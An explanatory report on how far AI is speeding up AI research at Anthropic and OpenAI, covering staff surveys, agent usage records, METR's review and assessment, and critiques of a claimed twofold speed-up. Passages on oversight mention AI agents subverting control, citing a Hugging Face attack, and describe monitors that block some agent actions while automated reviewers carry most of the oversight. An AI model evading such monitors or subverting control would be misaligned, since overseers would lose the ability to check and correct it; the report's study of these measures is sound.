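Anthropic's tests did little to show this. The model scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one internal set. On another set it scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 limit Anthropic had set for ruling out equivalence to an entry-level researcher. Anthropic also estimated, with low confidence, that its models had been improving at a fairly steady rate. The survey therefore became the main evidence.

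Anthropic asked 16 technical staff whether the model had a better than 50% chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given improvements to the software and tools around it. According to Anthropic, none of them thought it did. They reported that it couldn't manage week-long, ambiguous tasks by itself and knew too little about the organisation to set priorities. They estimated that it raised productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. In the terms of METR's survey, that is 1.3x to 8x, with a median of 2x.

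METR reviewed the argument that spring, with access to the survey questions and some other internal material. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the survey results provided little evidence about the overall risk. A major problem was that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had thought the chance was 40%, which would hardly support calling the risk "very low", they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could still have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold.

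Five of the 16 had initially given a different answer. Anthropic contacted them, and said they had either been thinking of another threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR pointed out that contacting only the people whose answers implied more risk could bias the result, because they might feel pressure to change their minds. It saw no sign of strong pressure, but it had only summaries of the conversations. One of the five never directly gave the lower answer, but Anthropic counted that person as a "no". The accurate result was 15 answers below 50% and one missing. METR classed this as a significant issue in its original review, but dropped the objection from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

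The survey's wording could also have influenced the answers. Its introduction described the survey as a main input for ruling the higher capability level in or out, and the key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR considered this framing and the small sample minor issues. It was more concerned that staff, like the participants in its 2025 trial, might misjudge AI's effect on their work, especially with a model they had used only briefly.

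METR also questioned whether the survey supported the conclusion, because AI could speed up progress enormously even if people still chose the research direction.

METR said that, with only the report's evidence, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. But it agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating an important field of research. This is a sensible reason to accept the conclusion in April, but Anthropic had no evidence from public use when it had to decide whether to release the model.

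METR recommended that future surveys include an answer such as "<1% chance", or let people give any percentage. It also wanted more respondents, neutral wording and a clear account of how long each person had used the model and with what access. It suggested that Anthropic could also track the efficiency of its algorithms and its spending on different parts of research. After its own survey in May, METR added that companies should ask about value instead of speed, and should ask managers or productivity researchers, who might judge the gains more objectively than the people doing the work.

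For its later Mythos model, Anthropic reported a poll of 130 people. A larger sample reduces random error, but if most employees overestimate how much AI helps them, polling more of them won't correct the average.

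## What do developers' own records show?

Surveys collect people's beliefs about how much AI helps, but AI companies also have records of what their staff and agents did. When a researcher asks an agent to repair a crashed training run, the company can log the request, every command the agent tries, the agent's running time and cost, and each time the researcher steps in. It can also track whether the repaired code was used and how many experiments followed. Anthropic argued in June that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring it requires direct evidence from inside the companies.

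OpenAI has published the most detail, in reports dated 6 September and 18 November 2026. Anthropic published an index of its research automation in September.

### More agents, running for longer

In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge the results and decide which systems to scale up or release.

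OpenAI's researchers' use of agents grew quickly over the autumn. In mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives a median of $1,500 for September and $2,400 for October. Daily use at the 90th percentile rose from $11,000 in September to $23,000 in October. OpenAI calculated these amounts at the prices it charges customers, so its own costs are presumably lower. At the $150 an hour that METR assumed for the NanoGPT contest, $2,400 would buy 16 hours of skilled human work.

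OpenAI also counts "agent-workdays", each equal to eight hours of continuous work by one agent. The Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports a rise from 0.5 to 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) dates the lower figure to May. The higher figure, from October, equals about 46 hours, or nearly two agents working around the clock. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers had run at least four agents at once, and over a tenth had run at least 16.

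In September, OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. This figure measures how long agents ran, so an agent that repeats a failing command all night adds as much to it as one that solves the problem. Fortune mistakenly described it as more than three days of research output for each day that people worked.

Other records show changes in how people work. Experiments per active experimenter reached a new high in August, although OpenAI's compute had also grown a lot. Researchers posted fewer requests for help in one of the main technical support channels, and one team stopped holding troubleshooting office hours because attendance had fallen. This drop in requests for help is better evidence than the amount of code or spending, because people presumably stopped asking colleagues only once the agents' answers were good enough. But it covers only troubleshooting,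 which is one of the easier parts of research to hand over.

### How often the agents succeed

According to OpenAI, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose between March and October, from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

In its September report, OpenAI used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that reviews records of past sessions and judges whether each one succeeded, rather than having experts mark the results. Task lengths are estimates of how long a person would take, since OpenAI didn't time people on these tasks. It left out sessions with uncertain outcomes and any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Naam notes in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the November report used an updated method, so it's safer to compare figures within one report than across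 the two.

Leaving out uncertain sessions could shift the results in either direction. Suppose 100 sessions include 40 successes, 47 failures and 13 that the classifier can't label. The reported success rate would be 40 out of 87, or 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40%, if all 13 were failures, to 53%, if all were successes.

Changes in what researchers delegate are a bigger problem, and OpenAI warns that they may explain part of the improvement. Suppose agents succeed on 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, and never get any better. If 26% of the tasks that researchers give them are easy, the overall success rate is 23%. If researchers learn what agents are good at and choose easy tasks 72% of the time, the rate rises to 46%, which is the entire improvement OpenAI reported.

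The reported rise could also understate the agents' improvement. OpenAI found that its researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level work, and they may also have chosen harder tasks within each length band. OpenAI could separate this change in tasks from the agents' improvement by rerunning a fixed sample of March's tasks with October's model.

Success also varies widely by type of work:

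| Type of work | Tasks agents completed on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication (broad category) | 69% |
| Analysis (broad category) | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure (broad category) | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for systems that serve models | 25% |

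Task length may explain some of these differences, since checking on a training run can be much quicker than writing a serving system. But the weakest results are in work that research depends on, so a team that can monitor its runs automatically still has to wait for someone to build the environments and launch the runs.

Judging by these figures, if OpenAI's "research intern" system can do several days' worth of research, it probably does so with someone correcting it along the way. Agents working alone in October failed about two-thirds of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. In the September report, more than half of the successful tasks of that length needed at least one human intervention.

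### Who had the ideas

OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, researchers in pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) credited every main idea to people, though AI had helped implement them.

Their answers were different for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on the same day as its November report. Some of the pre-training researchers had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but only began to work well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

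This is some of the only public evidence about the part of research that benchmarks mostly leave out. It relies on people's recollections and covers only the ideas that succeeded, and credit for an idea that emerged from a long conversation is hard to divide. Researchers told OpenAI that agents still lacked research taste and produced "AI slop" that needed close review before anyone scaled it up. One pre-training researcher believed they chose ideas better than AI did, but had no confidence that this would last.

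### What researchers would give up

OpenAI surveyed 101 research staff on what they would trade to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute.

The first answer implies a rough value for the agents. If 60% of a team with agents is worth as much as the whole team without them, each remaining person must be 1 / 0.6 = 1.67 times as productive. That is within the 1.4x to 2x range that METR's respondents gave for value. But the calculation assumes that everyone on the team contributes equally. Researchers who would lose their least productive colleagues first might accept a large cut in exchange for a much smaller increase in productivity.

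Another OpenAI poll asked researchers to choose between the newest internal model and a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. Of the 28 who answered, 27 preferred the newest model. The question closely resembles OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement, which also compares a model's help with that of a mid-career engineer. Taken at face value, the result suggests that the model has passed the threshold.

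However, the researchers' preference doesn't directly measure how much the model helps. They might prefer it for its convenience, since an engineer needs managing and can't work on 16 problems at once. Still, a 27-to-1 result is too lopsided to be an accident of the small sample, and it should at least prompt OpenAI to test the threshold more rigorously.

### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic tries to measure AI's share of all its research, including work that nobody delegated to AI. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which rates work on a scale developed by Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where AI works without any human involvement.

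At AL3, AI "collaborates", meaning it can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", though a person still gives it a high-level prompt and supervises while it completes most of the task, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. An AL5 system would, on its own, find a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use.

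Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research (AL4) in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the work Anthropic measured was at AL5. At least 64% was therefore at AL3, the collaborative level, where people direct AI closely.

The rise from 1% to 26% may make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose "leads" meant doing at least 80% of a task. If AI went from doing 75% of every task to doing 82%, the share of tasks it led would jump from zero to 100%, even though people's share of the work fell only from 25% to 18%. AI could also take over much more of the work within a level without changing the index.

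Anthropic based the index on internal work records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to rate them. A model might give too much credit to work by a similar model. The records may also favour AI, because an agent logs everything it does, while a researcher who solves a problem on a walk might write down only the answer. If the same model rated both months the same way, its bias would affect the 26% figure more than the rise. But the records may have changed as agents produced more of them, which could bias the rise too. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method.

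The index and OpenAI's success rates also measure different things, so they can't show which company has automated more. OpenAI's 46% covers only tasks that staff chose to give to agents, whereas Anthropic's 26% covers all the work it measured. A company whose agents succeeded at 90% of their tasks could score only 5% on Anthropic's index if its researchers rarely used agents.

### Why the share of code says less

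The most widely quoted figure from these companies is the share of their code that AI writes. Anthropic put its share at more than 80% of merged code in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Chan and colleagues cite a figure of 50% for new code at Google.

A high share of AI-written code doesn't necessarily mean a large gain in output. Suppose an engineer who used to write 100 lines a day now writes 20 and has AI write the other 80. The AI share is 80%, but output is unchanged. If the engineer instead still writes 100 lines and has AI write 100 more, the AI share is only 50%, but output has doubled.

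The measure also becomes less informative as it approaches 100%. If the first engineer kept writing 20 lines while AI's output rose from 80 lines to 180, total output would double, but the AI share would rise only from 80% to 90%. None of these numbers show who decided what the code should do, or whether anyone needed it.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more code. Anthropic called this a textbook example of Amdahl's law, the principle that the slower steps limit the whole process. The share of code Claude writes is good evidence that AI has changed how engineers work, but weak evidence about the speed of research.

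### Much shorter tasks than in the tests

Naam uses the company records to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. He estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, which published a similar chart with its Gemini Argon model. By contrast, METR's 80% time horizon had reached about four hours with Claude Mythos Preview by early 2026.

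For newer models without a METR measurement, Naam uses a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on Epoch's capabilities index. His estimates are 33 times longer than the tasks at OpenAI and 41 times longer than those at Google. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools. He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than expected from the benchmark trend. Google's chart covers only one period, so it can't show a trend.

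The gap in level is real, but part of it could come from METR's human times, which may be up to ten times too long for staff who already know the code. Naam accepts this and points out that his gaps are much larger than tenfold. The gap at OpenAI is 33-fold, or about 20 months of progress at one doubling every four months. If the full factor of ten applied there, the gap would be 3.3-fold, or about seven months.

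His claim about growth depends much more on the choice of an 80% success rate. METR's logistic curve can turn OpenAI's published success rates into approximate horizons, if each length band counts as a single task length in the middle of the band (2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints). The following figures are arithmetic on that basis:

| Success rate | Task length in March | Task length in October | Growth |
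|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 50 minutes | About 2 hours 15 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| 80% | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

At 80% success, progress looks slow, as Naam argues. At 50%, the same records imply a doubling time of about five months, only moderately slower than METR's latest trend. The calculation is rough because two points determine each curve exactly, so its fit can't be checked. The 80% figures are especially uncertain because they are far below the two bands. Still, the records alone don't establish that real work is falling far behind.

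An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that no agent could complete. If 15% of requests are impossible or too vague, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Given the slope of the October curve, the measured 80% horizon would then be about one-eighth as long as the horizon on feasible tasks, while the 50% horizon would be more than half as long. Naam adjusts for this, which requires estimating how many requests were impossible, and he reports that the uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions much.

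The best reply to Naam is that agents can speed up research without completing long tasks alone. A researcher can run several at once, discard the failures and correct the promising attempts. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz cites METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and stresses that METR's evidence included unreleased models missing from public charts. Models can improve faster and still be reliable only on short tasks. Naam's comparison is a good reason not to treat a 40-hour benchmark horizon as a week of unsupervised research, but it is much weaker evidence of how useful the agents are to people who supervise them.

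### What companies could report

Outsiders can't rerun OpenAI's classifier or read the messages behind Anthropic's index. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, writes in *When AI Builds AI* that public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". METR saw Anthropic's internal data and could freely share its overall conclusions about risk, but it had to leave out most of the evidence it had found most informative. Naam hardly uses Anthropic's data because the company hasn't released the kind of detail that OpenAI has. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations the same sort of access as its internal risk teams, and to have them monitor its published metrics.

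In March 2026, before any of these reports, Chan and colleagues proposed 11 metrics for tracking automation and its effects on safety and oversight. The companies now publish some information on several of them.

| Proposed metric | What is public in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tests of AI research ability | Anthropic and Amazon report results in their safety assessments |
| Trials comparing people with and without AI | METR's trials, from outside the companies |
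| Staff surveys on productivity | OpenAI's and Anthropic's polls |
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | A partial indicator: OpenAI reports that high-level planning is a minimal share of its agents' output |
| How researchers spend their time | OpenAI reports a 77% rise in documented work on safety and alignment from January to September |
| Reviews of how well oversight worked | Anthropic reports how many agent actions its monitors block, which doesn't show how many they miss |
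| Incidents of AI subverting control | Accounts of individual incidents, such as the Hugging Face attack |
| Number of researchers | Not among the companies' main automation figures |
| How compute is divided | Anthropic's safety share for one week; OpenAI's shifts between models |
| Capital share of research spending | Only a fragment, in OpenAI's spending on agents |
| Lists of what AI has permission to do | Not among the companies' main automation figures |

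The capital share is the fraction of the research budget spent on things such as chips rather than people. If a company spends $3 billion on compute and $1 billion on staff, its capital share is 75%. A rising share could be a sign that AI is replacing labour, but it could also mean that the company is training larger models or that chips have become more expensive.

In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 session transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reached a person. The quality of the oversight therefore depends mainly on the automated reviewers.

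Compute records can show what happens when a company restricts a model. After OpenAI tightened security around Astra in August, the compute allocated to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of the lost compute, so the total hardly changed. Anthropic reports that safety work used about 6% of the compute for its AI research in one July week, and 12% of the compute for AI-driven research. It cautions that safety research can take a lot of human time without needing much compute (Raj, *AI is now building AI*).

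Chan and colleagues argue that the metrics are most useful together. If AI made more of the high-stakes decisions while reviewers found more defects in its work, that would be more worrying than either change alone. They recognise that companies may not want to publish commercially sensitive figures. They suggest that companies report compute, capital share, subversion incidents and high-stakes decisions confidentially to governments, which could publish industry-wide totals.

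## Is AI speeding up AI progress as a whole?

Company records show AI doing more and more research work, but a company can do much more work without improving its models any faster. The most direct check is to measure whether successive models are improving at a faster rate. METR did this at Anthropic in autumn 2026 and concluded that the company's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before. Anthropic's staff reported being around 12 times as productive with AI. Both figures could be roughly right, because progress usually speeds up less than the work does.

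### Why progress speeds up less than the work

Amdahl's law gives the speed-up of a whole process, S, when only part of it gets faster:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

p is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets sped up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. In the earlier example, where coding took 60% of a research cycle and AI made it ten times faster, S is 1 / (0.4 + 0.06), or about 2.2. The table gives S for other values of p and s.

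| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 20 |

Once AI has made a step ten times faster, speeding it up further adds little, and extending AI's help to other steps adds much more. For example, making 80% of the work ten times faster saves more time than completing 60% of it instantly. The slowest remaining step therefore matters a lot, as Anthropic found with code review.

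The law assumes that people keep doing the same work in the same proportions. In practice, they can change their methods to do more of whatever has become easier. A researcher who can produce code with little effort might try an idea in ten small simulations before paying for one large training run, which saves some of the time that the law treats as fixed.

Limited compute can hold research back even more than slow human steps. Suppose a company's chips can run 100 experiments a month and its researchers write the code for 80. If AI lets them write the code for 800, the company can still run only 100, which is 25% more than before. AI could also help by choosing better experiments. If it raises the share that produce something useful from 10% to 20%, the company goes from 8 useful results a month to 20 with the same chips. This is one reason research taste matters so much to the argument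 about recursive self-improvement.

Research also tends to get harder as the easy ideas run out. Suppose each 10 points on a capabilities index take twice as much research as the 10 before. A company whose research effort doubles every year then gains a steady 10 points a year. If AI doubles its effort overnight, on top of the usual growth, the pace jumps to 20 points a year. But the company then reaches the harder problems sooner, so the pace drifts back towards 10 and the company ends up a year ahead of its old path. To stay at 20 points a year, its effort would have to double every six months, so AI would have to keep making researchers more productive every year.

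METR had these limits in mind when it started. It wrote that a clear acceleration at Anthropic would be surprising, because that would probably take a remarkable increase in inputs other than compute. The passage appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

### How to tell whether the pace has changed

METR's main public measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index. The index assigns each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, using the values that best fit all the known scores. Because it combines easy and hard benchmarks, a single trend line can cover several years of models, even though the newest models score near the maximum on the benchmarks that distinguished the oldest ones from each other.

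A point on such an index has no natural size, so "twice as fast" is meaningful only if a point near the top represents as much progress as a point near the bottom. A straight line on the index can also correspond to exponential growth by other measures. If every five points doubled the length of task that a model could complete, a gain of 15 points a year would multiply task length by 8, and a gain of 30 points a year would multiply it by 64. Anthropic's threshold likewise treats two years of growth in one year as a doubled pace.

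Epoch AI fits several curves to models' scores to test whether progress has sped up. The simplest is a straight line, y = a + bt, where y is the score, t is time, and b is the constant rate of progress. Another allows one bend, which Epoch keeps only if the better fit justifies the extra parameters. A third uses a separate line for reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, so that their line can start higher and rise faster. Epoch also tries several curves that steepen continuously, including a quadratic and an exponential.

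These curves could fit the same few years of data almost equally well but imply very different futures. Suppose scores rose 15 points a year until last autumn and 29 points since then. If progress shifted to a faster but steady rate, scores should rise about 29 more points next year. If one unusually large model caused a jump, the pace should return to about 15. If progress is continuously accelerating, next year's gain should be well above 29. One year of data after the change isn't enough to distinguish these possibilities with much confidence.

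Growth in a total can also accelerate when none of its parts speeds up, because the faster-growing parts become a larger share of it. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, looked for signs of faster progress in the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. This acceleration may reflect Anthropic's growing share of the total, since Anthropic had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. Suppose one company has 90% of the revenue and grows 3.5-fold every year, while the other has 10% and grows tenfold. The total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company's growth has sped up. An industry-wide trend in capabilities can accelerate in the same way when one developer overtakes another.

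### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included around 15 interviews with Anthropic employees. METR took nothing from Anthropic except free tokens (the units in which companies measure use of their models), which it used mostly for data analysis.

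According to METR's summary, which Mowshowitz quotes, the evidence included benchmark scores for internal models, the history of Anthropic's algorithmic efficiency, headcount, training compute in each area, spending on agents, and surveys of how much each team thought AI was helping. METR's staff also met frequently with the two Anthropic researchers whom METR considered best informed about acceleration. Anthropic held back a few items it thought too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models. METR therefore worked largely with scores and records that Anthropic had produced.

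METR estimated that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote a plainer version of this finding, that Anthropic appears to have made as much benchmark progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum thread that redraws METR's chart, puts the new trend at about 29 points a year. Dividing by 1.9 gives an old trend of about 15 points a year.

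Much of the case that Anthropic's models are improving faster than before rests on models that nobody outside the company can test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, codenamed Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. Mowshowitz concedes that without them, one could argue that Anthropic's scores jumped once, with its Mythos model, and otherwise rose at their old pace. Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of 1.7 times in the system card, or technical documentation, for its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models.

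METR repeated the calculation with different statistical methods and benchmarks, and with some models left out. The results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, but almost all were around two, according to Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The range shows how much the analyst's choices can affect the result when there are few models.

METR based its overall judgement on more than the index. Most of the METR staff who worked on the project came to believe that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they said they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. They also limited the claim to well-specified tasks and were less sure what it implied for broader work.

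METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, though METR kept the right to disclose that information had been redacted and whether the findings depended on it. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages. The public version has a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted hidden.

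METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to combine it. This ambiguity makes the redactions a bigger problem. There may be no decisive fact behind them, only more ambiguous evidence that METR's staff weighed as well as they could. Their agreement is still some evidence, especially as Mowshowitz notes that they hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. It would be stronger evidence if a second team could review the same material and reach its own conclusion.

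### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

A company can improve its models faster for many reasons other than AI, most obviously compute. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Anthropic was still using more compute all the time, which would have contributed to its progress. But compute that grows at a steady rate should produce progress at a steady rate, so compute could explain the acceleration only if its growth had sped up.

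METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It thinks other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Rodriguez says hiring, new data and a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, so it is much harder to check than the slope of the index.

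The public evidence for AI's role comes largely from people at Anthropic. One researcher told METR that the company had found promising directions only because staff could give Claude ten ideas at once and see what worked. Others described early signs of Claude doing research on its own in several parts of the training process. But the speedup METR heard about came mostly from AI assisting people.

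Rodriguez also points out that the line steepened in October 2025, about when Claude became good enough to write code unaided for hours. This timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model takes months to design and train, so researchers did much of the work behind the models of late 2025 before Claude could do this. If AI assistance caused the speed-up, scores should start rising faster some time after the assistants improved. dprkay expects a fairly long delay for the same reason, and METR's view that other causes mattered in late 2025 is consistent with one.

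The 12-fold productivity figure is even less informative. It comes from informal Slack polls in which people using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated their own gain. The average was double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the answers very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into them, and because a gain for individuals is not the same as a gain for the whole company.

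Amdahl's law shows that a large speed-up in part of the research can produce a much smaller one overall. If AI made one part 12 times faster, the whole would be twice as fast only if that part had originally taken about 55% of the time. If it had taken 30%, the whole would be only 1.4 times faster. Even at 55%, doubling the part's speed-up from 6-fold to 12-fold would raise the overall speed-up only from 1.8-fold to 2-fold. Staff could therefore honestly report that their productivity had doubled in a few months while the company's pace hardly changed.

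Extra low-value tasks may also inflate their answers, a problem METR had raised with its own survey in May. Kwa's estimate of a more than twofold gain is closer to METR's result, but it also concerns researchers' output.

METR then asked whether the acceleration could continue. It found no sign that a shortage of algorithmic ideas, data, or compute for training or experiments would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. This may be the most surprising conclusion in the assessment, since diminishing returns are usually expected. It is also among the least secure, because METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it got more detail, and Anthropic redacted the analysis. Since METR saw neither a bottleneck nor strongly diminishing returns, it warned of a significant risk that better models would accelerate progress further.

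METR says its estimate of the acceleration could be wrong in either direction. It may be too low if METR gave too little weight to signs that some growth rates had recently risen again, to the further automation of research, or to evidence that real-world impact has sometimes grown faster than the AECI. It may be too high if other factors contributed more than METR thought, if the index favours work that is easy to check, or if Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. Critics have focused on the last possibility and on one very large model.

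### Other readings of the same scores

Rodriguez thinks the best objection to METR's result comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier Claude models, and a larger run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for this jump, Ord finds that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

Anthropic's own scores give some support to the idea of a jump. It reported that Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the trend of its earlier models, while Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only about one point above. Subtracting 5.8 points from the year's gain of 29 leaves about 23, which is 1.5 times the old rate of 15 points a year. dprkay fitted METR's chart in a similar way and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one matched quite well. A jump alone did not, because the later models rose further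 and further above the old line.

The estimate depends partly on whether improvement from a larger model counts as faster progress. If Anthropic increases its training compute in occasional big steps, progress will look faster over a period that begins shortly before a step than over one that ends shortly before it. METR's finding about compute covers the overall growth of training compute, so it doesn't show how much one big step added to the scores in a single year. But it would be unfair to remove the Mythos jump and leave any earlier jumps in the baseline. Several more models of different sizes should make this clearer, since a single jump matters less over a longer period.

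The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that METR reached its conclusion mainly for other reasons, and that the index was just the part Anthropic allowed it to publish. METR does say that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. This is a fair defence of METR's judgement, but readers who doubt the index have no other evidence to examine.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raises a different objection, about the comparison with OpenAI, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread that began in 2024. nostalgebraist points out that the leading scores on Epoch's index also began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, almost entirely because of OpenAI, which had just introduced reasoning models. The scores of Anthropic's models accelerated by about the same amount, but only about a year later.

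OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, and Anthropic replaced OpenAI in the lead. If AI assistance had doubled a pace that had already doubled, the leading models would now be improving about four times as fast as in early 2024, which they aren't. nostalgebraist therefore asks whether Anthropic's speed-up is just the gain from training models to reason with large-scale reinforcement learning, which came later at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's speed-up in 2024, because the agents of that time weren't good enough.

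This objection is harder to answer than Ord's. OpenAI's scores kept rising at their new, faster rate after 2024, which suggests that a change in training method, or at least something other than coding agents, can speed up progress for a long time. That weakens the argument that only AI assistance could explain why Anthropic's speed-up has lasted. METR's exclusion of training compute doesn't rule out a change in training method, because a company can change how it uses compute without increasing the total any faster.

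Future scores could help distinguish between the two explanations. If Anthropic was adopting a method that OpenAI already had, its scores should keep rising in a straight line at the new rate. If AI assistance is the main cause and the assistants keep improving, the line should get steeper. METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently increased, which would favour AI assistance, but the specific rates and the size of the increase aren't public.

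METR also found a smaller effect when it included models from all developers, with the estimated acceleration falling from 1.9 to 1.4 times. This matches Ord's figure, but for a different reason. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, so that part of the speed-up was catching up. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the comparison would make Anthropic look slower than it is. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but according to Rodriguez he came away convinced.

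The lower figure may be more relevant to AI progress as a whole. METR studied one company, and IFP had noted in August that Epoch's public index showed no recent speed-up across the industry. If a company starts behind, it can double its own pace while the best available models improve only a little faster. But Anthropic no longer seems to be behind, so any further acceleration in its models should also appear in the industry's leading scores.

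All these slopes come from tasks with clear answers. Naam argues from company records that progress on real research work has been much slower, although those records come from OpenAI and Google rather than Anthropic. On the other hand, METR observed that improvement in mathematics test scores hadn't sped up much, even as AI systems were beginning to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. A test of harder or messier work might therefore show more or less acceleration than the index does.

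### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

Anthropic's threshold of a doubled pace is close enough to METR's estimate that small differences in definition determine whether it has been crossed. Anthropic wrote in its public August Risk Report that the research speed-up from AI was significant but less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes Anthropic as less sure in the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the overall speed-up could plausibly exceed two.

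Brinsa reports that METR used numbers from the private version to calculate the speed-up implied by one leading indicator, and got 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's sentence was literally true, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3 or 1.5. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

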